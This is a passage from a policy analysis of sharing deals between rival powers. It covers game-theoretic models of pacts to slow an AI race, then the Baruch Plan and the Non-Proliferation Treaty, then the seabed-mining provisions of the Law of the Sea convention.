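In the first test, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's technology. It cannot make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would also expose the research. For some values of the model's parameters, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader would refuse the deal. For others, the laggard complies even though nobody can check. This happens, for instance, when transformative AI is likely to take a long time or when accidents are frequent or very harmful. The small chance of overtaking the leader is then not worth the cost of the research.

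In the second, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule rather than one for every discovery. The gap between them can now vary, because the leader may make several discoveries between two deliveries, or none. After a long run without discoveries, the leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this apart from cheating, so the deal collapses. Such a pact can still work if discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of being transformative.

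These tests are demanding because one side has no means of checking. But in each of them the other side can see everything, which is unlikely between real rivals. Other models give secrecy a larger role. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can slow down to let safety research catch up, and that see each other's progress only after a delay. When the risk of disaster is moderate, both can keep to a slower pace only if the delay is short, because with a long delay a firm that secretly speeds up has a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. When the risk is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace however long the delay, and when it is low they race even if the delay is short.

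*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but can also increase the danger. A pact that required regular disclosure would have to allow for both effects.

### Newer models of when countries hold back

Later models ask a related question: when would rivals accept limits on AI without any exchange of technology?

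#### Joining a treaty with an 80% chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", consider a treaty that both sides could check through special processors built into AI chips. They give the treaty a value of 1 to each side. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which a race brings about with some probability. A country should stay out of the treaty only if

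(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) > 1.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. With these numbers, a country prefers the treaty if its chance of winning is below 74%.

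They also claim that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. Their example does not support this. It gives 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is above 1, so the leader would do better by racing. The claim holds if the chance of catastrophe is above about 17%, or if winning is worth less than about 1.39. Neither assumption is extreme, but the result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 and the risk stays at 10%, a country with more than a 56% chance of winning would refuse to join.

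Aarne and Petrie add that the laggard could offer concessions to bring a reluctant leader into the treaty. In the example, the treaty would have to be worth 1.08 to the leader instead of 1. Benefits would then flow from the weaker country to the stronger one, the opposite of most benefit-sharing proposals.

They also accept that losing to a rival is probably not as bad as a catastrophe, since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Giving defeat some value would make racing somewhat more attractive, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low.

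#### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything of economic value. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and both states suffer. A state that pauses takes no such risk but gives its rival a speed advantage. The key number is the harm from losing control, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

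Suppose the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, two equally capable states would each stick to a joint pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But a joint race is also stable until losing control is about 8.9 times as bad, because neither state wants to pause alone. Between those two ratios, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

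Now suppose one state is ahead and would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. It would keep to a joint pause even if losing control would do little harm, because it still expects to win after the pause, and to do so safely. The laggard would keep to the pause only if the harm from losing control were at least about 3.1 times the value of a safe win, because racing while the leader pauses would raise its chance of winning from 20% to about 53%. A wider gap therefore makes the leader more willing to hold back and the laggard less willing, which is the opposite of its effect in Stafford and Trager's model.

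The model has no payments between the states, but it shows what sharing might achieve. If the loser could expect benefits worth 30% of a safe win, instead of nothing, the laggard would accept a joint pause at a cost of about 1.9 instead of 3.1. The calculation assumes that the winner gives up nothing to provide these benefits. It also assumes that the loser can count on receiving them, but the problem of trust that undermines cash payments applies here too.

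Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about losing control is growing. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. This is good evidence that people are more worried, but the model depends on how the American and Chinese governments would each weigh a loss of control against beating the other, and it is little evidence of that.

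#### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each deal does to the race.

| Model | Who holds back | Who can still win under the deal | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | Only the laggard | The leader | Laggard more willing, leader less |
| Aarne and Petrie | Both | Neither | Laggard more willing, leader less |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both | Either, with the same odds as before | Leader more willing, laggard less |

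Under the treaty, a strong leader hesitates because it gives up a likely victory. Under the moratorium, the leader only delays its victory, while the laggard gives up a chance to get ahead. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader does not have to wait, but it must give the laggard technology to keep it out of the race, and it will do so only while the laggard is a threat. Governments negotiating a pause would therefore need to settle what happens to the leader's advantage when the pause ends, since this largely determines which of them needs compensation.

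The leader's threshold for refusing is similar in the two models where it resists. In Stafford and Trager's numerical case, the leader shares when it would win a race about 76% of the time and refuses at about 83%. Aarne and Petrie's limit is 74%. This similarity is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, none of which come from measuring real governments.

Aarne and Petrie's calculation and the moratorium model each cover a single decision, so they cannot show a deal weakening as the gap changes. Stafford and Trager's model can, but its basic conditions never change, so a discovery is as likely in the fiftieth period as in the first. Because computing power is growing quickly, an agreement might hold for a while and then stop being worthwhile. In one example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), voluntary cooperation is possible for only about 19 months.

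Stafford and Trager also assume that the laggard learns nothing from the leader unless the leader chooses to share, which in their model includes relaxing export controls. In practice, ideas leak through publications, products and people who change jobs. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes such leaks, and in its main calibration, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from them. A laggard in that position would already get much of what the pact offers, so the leader would have to offer more or find a way to stop the leaks.

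### What models with two countries leave out

A leader that reaches a deal with one laggard may still face others. Each might ask for the same technology, and every additional recipient would reduce the value of what the leader has left. A country might also refuse to sign, hoping that others would hold back anyway. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain, and Stafford and Trager leave the question to future work.

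If there are two leaders, a laggard could reject one's offer and turn to the other, so each leader might share more than these models suggest. But a recipient might pass the technology on, so it could spread further than either leader wanted.

All three models treat each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, American AI companies would have to hand over discoveries they regard as their own property, and a president who signed the deal might leave office before the first few deliveries. Stafford and Trager argue that the model still applies to private research as long as one government has easier access to it than the other, for instance through export controls. Such controls may be enough to keep technology from a rival, but making a company teach a rival how to use the technology would be much harder.

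The two countries' payoffs also leave out the harm that accidents would do to people elsewhere and the benefits those people might get from new technology. Stafford and Trager point out that a pact that suits both countries could still be too permissive about the most dangerous research, or could delay discoveries that the rest of the world badly needs.

Most countries cannot enter an AI race. In the model, the leader shares technology with a laggard because the laggard's research could otherwise threaten the leader's victory or cause damaging accidents. Kenya, for example, cannot credibly threaten to build transformative AI first, and it has too little compute to cause many accidents at the frontier. A leader following this logic would share with China before it shared with Kenya. To get anything, a country like Kenya would need to offer something the model does not include, such as minerals,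 electricity, a market or a vote in an international body.

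## Nuclear technology: the Baruch Plan that failed and the treaty that passed

In 1946 the United States offered to share nuclear technology through an international authority if other countries gave up trying to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1968 the two countries jointly offered the rest of the world a less generous deal, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which both kept their own weapons. The treaty now has 191 parties.

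### The order of concessions in 1946

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when the financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, addressed the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity capable of threatening world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries could still run research reactors and produce some nuclear power under licence, using "denatured" fuel supplied by the authority. Many people then believed nobody could turn this fuel into a bomb. They were wrong (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*), so the peaceful benefits on offer would have carried some military potential.

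The authority would also spread its plants around the world. Baruch took this idea from an earlier American report, which proposed it so that no country would have all the plants if the arrangement collapsed. Baruch warned that a country that seized a plant on its territory might have a bomb within 12 months.

The concessions would come in roughly this order:

1. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.
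2. It would take control of the dangerous plants, and the United States would disclose more of what it knew at each stage.
3. Once the controls worked and punishments for violators were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its full knowledge of how to make them.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets before the United States gave up any weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could abandon the process partway through and lose little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, raised the same objection in 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium and thorium, and that the plan required it to show both at once.

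Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Each government wanted the other to make the irreversible concession first, and neither could credibly promise to make its own later.

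Baruch spent much of his effort insisting that no country should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. Wallace and others replied that the veto hardly mattered. They argued that if a great power broke the agreement, the remaining countries would be free to respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, and no vote would strengthen or weaken that threat.

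#### Whether a better sequence would have worked

A more even exchange of concessions would have removed one Soviet objection, but probably not the main one. In August 1945, ten months before the plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his personal files. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's recollection may have been self-serving, but the date of the crash programme supports it.

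American officials were also reluctant. Many expected to keep their monopoly for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called the contrast between Soviet and American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Both governments therefore thought they would do well without an agreement. When both sides are this confident, what they expect to get without a deal can add up to more than any deal could provide, even if a deal would in fact leave both better off. The Soviet Union was also much closer to a bomb than the Americans believed, and tested one in August 1949, less than three years after the commission's vote on the plan. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that close prefers to race.

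The knowledge on offer was worth less to the Soviet Union than many Americans assumed. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret", but scientists kept explaining that the basic science was already public and that the hard part was industrial. In August 1945 the American government published a semi-technical account of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 translated copies.

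Inspection was another obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to assure the United States that there was no secret Soviet bomb would also have exposed the Soviet Union's military weaknesses. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union was expected to veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough on its own.

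### From Atoms for Peace to a treaty

President Eisenhower made a much smaller offer in December 1953. Under his Atoms for Peace programme, the United States would help other countries with reactors, nuclear fuel and training, provided they used these for civilian purposes. The programme led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and inspect what suppliers had provided.

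Recipients did not have to place the rest of their nuclear work under inspection, and early controls were weak. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use both peacefully, but it used plutonium from the reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974 and described the test as a peaceful explosion.

The superpowers did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons until China tested a bomb in 1964. In his contribution to *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds this puzzling, because a far-sighted leading power would have made rules in the 1950s, when its advantage was greatest. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union shared nuclear technology with their friends and compromised on a treaty only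 after their lead had been shrinking for more than a decade.

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967 to a committee in Geneva that included eight nonaligned countries, among them India, Brazil, Mexico and Sweden. The main prohibitions were that the nuclear-weapon states would not pass on nuclear weapons and that other states would not acquire them. These hardly changed after that, but the terms around them changed a good deal.

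| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Final text of 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections (Article III) | Left blank | IAEA inspections of civilian nuclear material in all non-nuclear members, with agreements made singly or as a group |
| Civilian technology (Article IV) | A right to nuclear energy and to exchange information | The same right, extended to equipment and materials, and a duty to help other members |
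| Peaceful nuclear explosions (Article V) | An aim in the preamble | A promise to share any benefits cheaply |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | An aim in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Duration (Article X) | Unlimited | 25 years, followed by a vote on extension |

#### Who could make the superpowers pay

West Germany and Italy could have built nuclear weapons, and a treaty without them would have missed much of its purpose. They already accepted inspections by Euratom, the European Communities' nuclear agency, and feared that outside inspectors would pass industrial secrets to competitors. Article III therefore lets countries make an inspection agreement with the IAEA as a group, which gave Euratom a continuing role. The article also requires that inspections not hamper economic development. In December 1967, the United States and Britain responded to complaints that inspections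 would burden only their competitors by offering to open their own civilian plants to inspectors.

Mexico could not threaten anyone with a bomb, but it helped shape several articles of the treaty. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* describes how it pressed for better access to civilian technology, a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions, and recognition of regional nuclear-free zones such as the one it was promoting in Latin America. American and Soviet negotiators reworked its proposals until both sides could accept them. Mexico had leverage because the superpowers wanted the UN General Assembly to endorse the treaty and most countries to join it, and both goals required other countries' support.

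The wording of Article IV shows what this pressure could achieve. An American telegram in the National Security Archive contains a draft under which members could take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information. In the final version, they "undertake to facilitate" this exchange, which was extended to equipment and materials. Members able to do so must help develop civilian nuclear energy elsewhere, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. But the article sets no amount or deadline, and it doesn't require anyone to sell a particular reactor to a particular country.

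The non-nuclear states got the treaty to require good-faith negotiations on disarmament, but they did not get a deadline for the nuclear powers to reduce their weapons or a binding promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. India, which had wanted more on both points, refused to sign.

The treaty also left members a legal way to approach the bomb. As the text neared approval, a State Department analyst warned that a country could reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member in good standing, then withdraw and quickly build a weapon. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that the analyst wanted the United States to remain present around the world so that vulnerable countries would feel less need for a bomb. That protection was probably worth more to American allies than anything in Article IV.

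### Whether the technology was ever a payment

In a 2014 article, Dane Swango argued that civilian nuclear technology was not much of an inducement to join the treaty, which people often describe as a grand bargain in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for that technology and eventual disarmament. According to reviews by Gavin and colleagues, he had two main reasons. First, the countries most in need of help were the least able to build a bomb, while those that worried Washington had advanced industries and might lose sales if they had to share what they knew. Second, the United States was already giving nuclear assistance to countries that suited its interests, and the treaty did not stop it from helping countries that stayed out.

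Countries could get nuclear assistance without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the assistance gave them no reason to sign. Article III of the treaty reinforces Swango's point, because it lets members supply a non-member as long as inspectors have access to the supplied material and equipment, which means the non-member can keep the rest of its programme secret.

Jane Vaynman, another reviewer, accepts that the promise was hollow but reads Swango's evidence as showing that it still helped make the treaty acceptable. *Into the bargain*, a doctoral dissertation on the negotiations, goes further and argues that cooperation between the superpowers was necessary but not sufficient, and that the need for international consensus let countries without nuclear weapons write their preferences into the text. This is a fair reply on the principles of disarmament and peaceful use, since the superpowers'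 early draft contained much less of either, but it does not show that any country signed because it expected a reactor.

Better evidence of a direct exchange comes from outside the treaty's text. Britain agreed to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, with the Netherlands and West Germany. The United States supported this partly because it expected the project to make West Germany, which could have built a bomb, more likely to sign the treaty. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the project, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme.

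Suppliers later attached stricter conditions to nuclear assistance. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed after India's 1974 explosion, agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under inspection, with an exception for the recognised nuclear powers. This put countries outside the treaty at a disadvantage they had not faced in 1968. But in 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty and had a growing arsenal. India had leverage that smaller countries lacked because it offered a large market and a possible alliance against China.

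### How far the treaty limited the spread of weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all tested a bomb before 1968, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea is the only country that joined and later tested its first weapon, which it did after announcing its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991.

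Kennedy's warning is a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and many countries that could afford a bomb had other reasons not to build one, including cost and American protection. Countries that didn't want a bomb also had less to lose by joining. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result weakens the argument that the treaty only attracted countries that would have stayed non-nuclear anyway, though no statistical adjustment can fully account for what governments secretly want.

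#### Civilian help and military programmes

Several studies suggest that sharing nuclear technology worked against the treaty's purpose. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons after receiving sensitive help from another state, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or plants for making it. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received even peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat. He argued that civilian projects train engineers and make a bomb look cheaper, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to build one.

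*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that countries receiving IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes producing and processing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the treaty because the IAEA both provides the technology and checks that nobody misuses it.

Some of the correlation may arise because governments considering a bomb have a strong reason to seek fuel-cycle help. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller argues that civilian programmes make weapons easier to build but also easier to detect, and make countries more vulnerable to sanctions. He found that countries with such programmes were not significantly more likely to obtain a bomb. The findings conflict less than they appear to because they concern different kinds of help. An enrichment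 plant can produce material for a bomb directly, while a power reactor that runs on imported fuel gives its supplier leverage.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that suppliers, especially the United States, have used offers of civilian assistance to persuade countries to join the treaty and accept its inspections. If she is right, studies that count only the weapons risk of assistance miss part of its effect. Her argument also partly answers Swango, because a supplier could make help conditional on membership even though nothing in the treaty required it to.

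That tactic works only if suppliers act together. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, although Brazil was outside the treaty. The United States pressed its ally to cancel the sale. West Germany refused, but the two countries never carried out most of the agreement. Gavin and colleagues use cases like this to question Kroenig's theory that suppliers share sensitive technology mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an enemy's enemy. West Germany, for example, wanted export orders. When suppliers compete for orders, buyers get better terms and a single supplier is less able to impose conditions.

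### Why the nuclear powers kept one promise better than the other

The nuclear powers and other suppliers have shared a good deal under Article IV. About 30 countries operate nuclear power stations, many with foreign designs or fuel, and the IAEA helps far more countries with uses such as cancer treatment and crop research. But suppliers decided what to share, and after 1974 they increasingly withheld enrichment and reprocessing technology, even though Article IV recognises every member's right to civilian nuclear energy. Article V promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had hoped to use for digging canals and releasing natural gas. These explosions never became practical, so there were no benefits to share.

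Disarmament has been less steady. The world's stock of warheads kept growing after 1968, reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. Most of the reductions came from deals between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, and there is little sign that pressure from non-nuclear members caused them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must pursue disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion, as Timerbaev (2020) notes. The opinion was advisory, and no court can make a nuclear power comply.

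The difference follows from what each promise requires a country to give up. A country that sells a reactor gains money and influence, and it can stop delivering fuel if relations sour. A country that gives up warheads loses power and gains little unless its rivals do the same. Article VI is therefore much closer to power sharing, and the non-nuclear members have no practical way to punish a nuclear power that neglects it. They could leave the treaty, but they would lose access to technology, alarm their neighbours and perhaps provoke an attack.

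States without nuclear weapons could once collectively threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse, because its original term was 25 years and members had to decide in 1995 whether it would continue. They extended it indefinitely in return for political commitments: a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

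#### The 2026 review conference

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met in New York in April and May 2026 and failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document. The immediate dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

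The five recognised nuclear powers disagree about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the conference's draft. The final version included only a call for "constructive dialogue" that might lead to arms control talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had already expired. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

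The treaty remains in force, however, and members have scheduled another review for 2031. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that members still voice strong support for it but have done little to follow through. Most of them still have reason to keep their side of the deal whatever the nuclear powers do, because each country is safer if its neighbours have no bomb. That probably explains more of the treaty's survival than either Article IV or Article VI. The attacks on Iran may weaken this logic for governments that fear a stronger enemy, since inspections did not protect its nuclear sites. But Iran is unusual because the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its inspection agreement.

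### Safety technology that even rivals want to share

Nuclear safety and security technology, which prevents accidents and unauthorised launches, should be the easiest kind to share, since a nuclear accident could harm everyone. Jeffrey Ding tests this in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) by studying American attempts to share such technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. He finds that political will is not enough when the technology is complex. Engineers cannot write down everything another country needs to know, so specialists from both sides have to work closely together, and either side may reveal how its weapons work or where they are vulnerable.

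The Soviet case was relatively easy because the technology was simple. In the early 1960s American officials wanted Moscow to know about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. They could explain the principle in public, and Soviet engineers could design locks of their own. Later locks were built deep into the weapon, so helping another country install one could mean discussing the design of that country's warheads.

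Pakistani officials also suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons, Sanger and Broad reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007). The United States gave Pakistan other help, such as training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites. A country could be similarly suspicious of AI safety methods if using them meant exposing its most advanced models to a rival.

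Cooperation with Russia went further in the 1990s. American and Russian weapons scientists visited one another's laboratories and worked together on protecting nuclear material, which built the trust that more sensitive work required. Similar contacts between American and Chinese laboratories broke down in 1999 amid allegations of Chinese espionage, before they reached that point.

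## Deep-sea mining: gains promised to all countries before anyone had earned them

Countries agreed to share the gains from deep-sea mining before anyone had made any, whereas the United States already had nuclear technology when countries negotiated over it. The ocean floor far from land holds vast numbers of polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1960s, only a few rich countries had companies that might one day lift these nodules from four kilometres down. In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national limits should belong to everyone. He estimated that it could provide about $5 billion a year for poor countries by 1975.

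In December 1970 the UN General Assembly declared this part of the seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", with no votes against. Like the Windfall Clause, this was a promise about gains that nobody had yet, so nobody had to give anything up to make it. It should also have been easier to keep than a promise to share an AI windfall, because nobody owned the nodules, whereas AI companies own their models.

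Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that commercial-scale seabed mining has still not begun anywhere. There has therefore never been any mining revenue to share. The common area also turned out to be less valuable than it first seemed. While governments were negotiating a treaty, coastal states claimed the seabed's resources out to at least 200 nautical miles, including nearly all the accessible oil and gas. The remaining common area held mostly metals that nobody knew how to mine at a profit.

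### How the 1982 treaty would have shared the gains

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty Timor-Leste later used against Australia, turned the 1970 declaration into law. Under Part XI, no country may claim any of the international seabed, and all rights to its minerals belong to mankind as a whole. According to the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, mining must benefit every country, including landlocked ones, with particular consideration for developing states. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds equitably.

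The 1982 terms offered developing countries much more than money. A company from an industrial country would have had to do the following:

1. Find an area large enough for two mines and give the Authority its survey data. The Authority would reserve one half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company of its own.
2. Promise to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market. This duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began production, and it also covered developing countries that wanted to mine a reserved site.
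3. Get a production permit under a ceiling that tied seabed nickel output to growth in world demand, in order to protect mines on land.
4. Pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year until production began, and then a share of the metal's value or of the profits.

Suppose a mine produced metal worth $1 billion a year. Under the simpler of two payment schedules, the company would owe $50 million (5%) a year for the first ten years and $120 million (12%) a year after that. The company could instead pay a smaller charge plus a share of its profits. That share started at 35% and could reach 70% on the highest returns in later years. The company might also owe tax at home.

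Member governments would also have financed the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Payments alone would have been ordinary benefit sharing. Giving the Enterprise surveyed sites, technology and capital would have been closer to power sharing, because companies would have helped set up a competitor.

### Why the United States and others stayed out

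The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, while Britain and West Germany abstained and later declined to sign. President Reagan accepted most of the convention but objected to Part XI. He opposed the compulsory sale of private technology and the limits on production, and wanted more influence for the countries that would supply most of the money.

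He also objected to the rules for amending the treaty. A review conference would open 15 years after commercial mining began. If it could not reach consensus within five years, it could propose changes that would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. A company might therefore invest under one set of terms and end up working under another. Here the strongest country feared that a majority of weaker ones would rewrite the deal, whereas in most of the deals examined so far, the weaker side had to worry that the stronger one would break its promises.

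The United States could refuse the treaty because it already had its own seabed mining law. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980, let American companies explore and mine the international seabed under American licences. Congress meant the law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect, and included a small tax on the minerals to raise money for international sharing. The tax expired in 1990 without raising anything. In 1984 the United States and seven other industrial countries agreed to avoid overlapping claims.

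Developing countries had hoped to make the mining terms harder to refuse. Negotiators had treated the convention as a package, so a country that wanted guaranteed passage through straits, which mattered a great deal to the American navy, would have to accept the mining terms too. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's navigation rules anyway, as existing customary law, and would expect other countries to respect its rights under them. The United States thus got much of what it wanted from the package without accepting the mining terms.

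### What changed in 1994

By November 1993, 60 countries, almost all of them developing, had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. They would then have a Seabed Authority with little money and no mining technology. The industrial states would face a treaty under which any mining rights they granted themselves were invalid. Both sides therefore had a reason to finish the informal talks that the UN secretary-general had started in 1990.

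The result was the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the 1982 text wherever the two conflict. In the resolution adopting it, the Assembly cited "a growing reliance on market principles" as one reason for the changes.

| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the seabed | Common heritage, no national claims | Same |
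| Sharing the proceeds | Equitable, with regard to developing states | Same principle, amounts still open |
| Reserved sites | Half of each area a company surveys | Same, but the company may apply for the reserved half if the Enterprise leaves it unused for 15 years |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies must sell it if the open market does not | Purchase on the open market or through joint ventures, with help from companies on request |
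| Payments by companies | Detailed schedule, including $1 million a year before production | Rates to follow later, in line with those for mining on land |
| Production | Ceiling on nickel | No ceiling, ordinary trade rules |
| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds, with a veto for a majority of any main interest group |
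| Changing the rules | Three-quarters of members can bind the rest | No special review conference |
| Developing countries with competing mines on land | Compensation or other help | A fund paid from the Authority's surplus revenue |

The industrial states removed or softened almost every term that would have required them or their companies to give up something definite. The change to the terms on technology transfer is typical. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), which prints the old and new clauses together, shows that the general duty to promote technology transfer remains. But if a developing country cannot buy the technology it needs, the Authority may now only ask companies to help, in ways "consistent with the effective protection of intellectual property rights".

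The new voting rules matter just as much. One of the Council's interest groups is made up of four large consumers of the metals, and another of four countries with the largest investments in seabed mining. Any three members of either group can block a decision. Developing countries also vote as a group and can block decisions, but a veto is most useful to the side that wants to keep things as they are.

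#### What the majority got in return

In return, developing countries got most of the states that could pay for the Authority and might one day mine the seabed to take part. The agreement could not take effect until 40 states had consented, including at least seven from a list of countries with early seabed investments. Five of those seven had to be developed countries. Germany, Japan, France and Britain had all joined by 1997. With these countries in the system, developing countries' smaller claim was probably worth more than a larger claim would have been without them.

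Developing countries conceded a great deal to meet American objections, and the Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement. But the Senate has never approved the agreement or the convention, and developing countries had no way to take back their concessions.

The reserved sites, though, gave some very small countries something to trade, because a company sponsored by a developing country can get access to them. Two companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga obtained exploration contracts in 2011 and 2012, and both now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The 1994 agreement also lets a country demand that the Authority finish its mining rules within two years if the country's company plans to mine. Nauru made this demand in 2021, but the Authority missed the deadline.

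### American permits outside the Authority

In April 2025 the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) told the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 act, to speed up permits for the international seabed. The order treats seabed metals as a matter of national security and competition with China. It also asks officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism is feasible, but does not say who would receive a share or how much. The United States would presumably set the terms of any such mechanism, whereas the treaty gives other countries a legal claim.

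In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The next day, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich area between Hawaii and Mexico (Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). Its original plan had covered about 25,000 square kilometres. Parts of the new area overlap with areas its sister companies hold through Nauru and Tonga.

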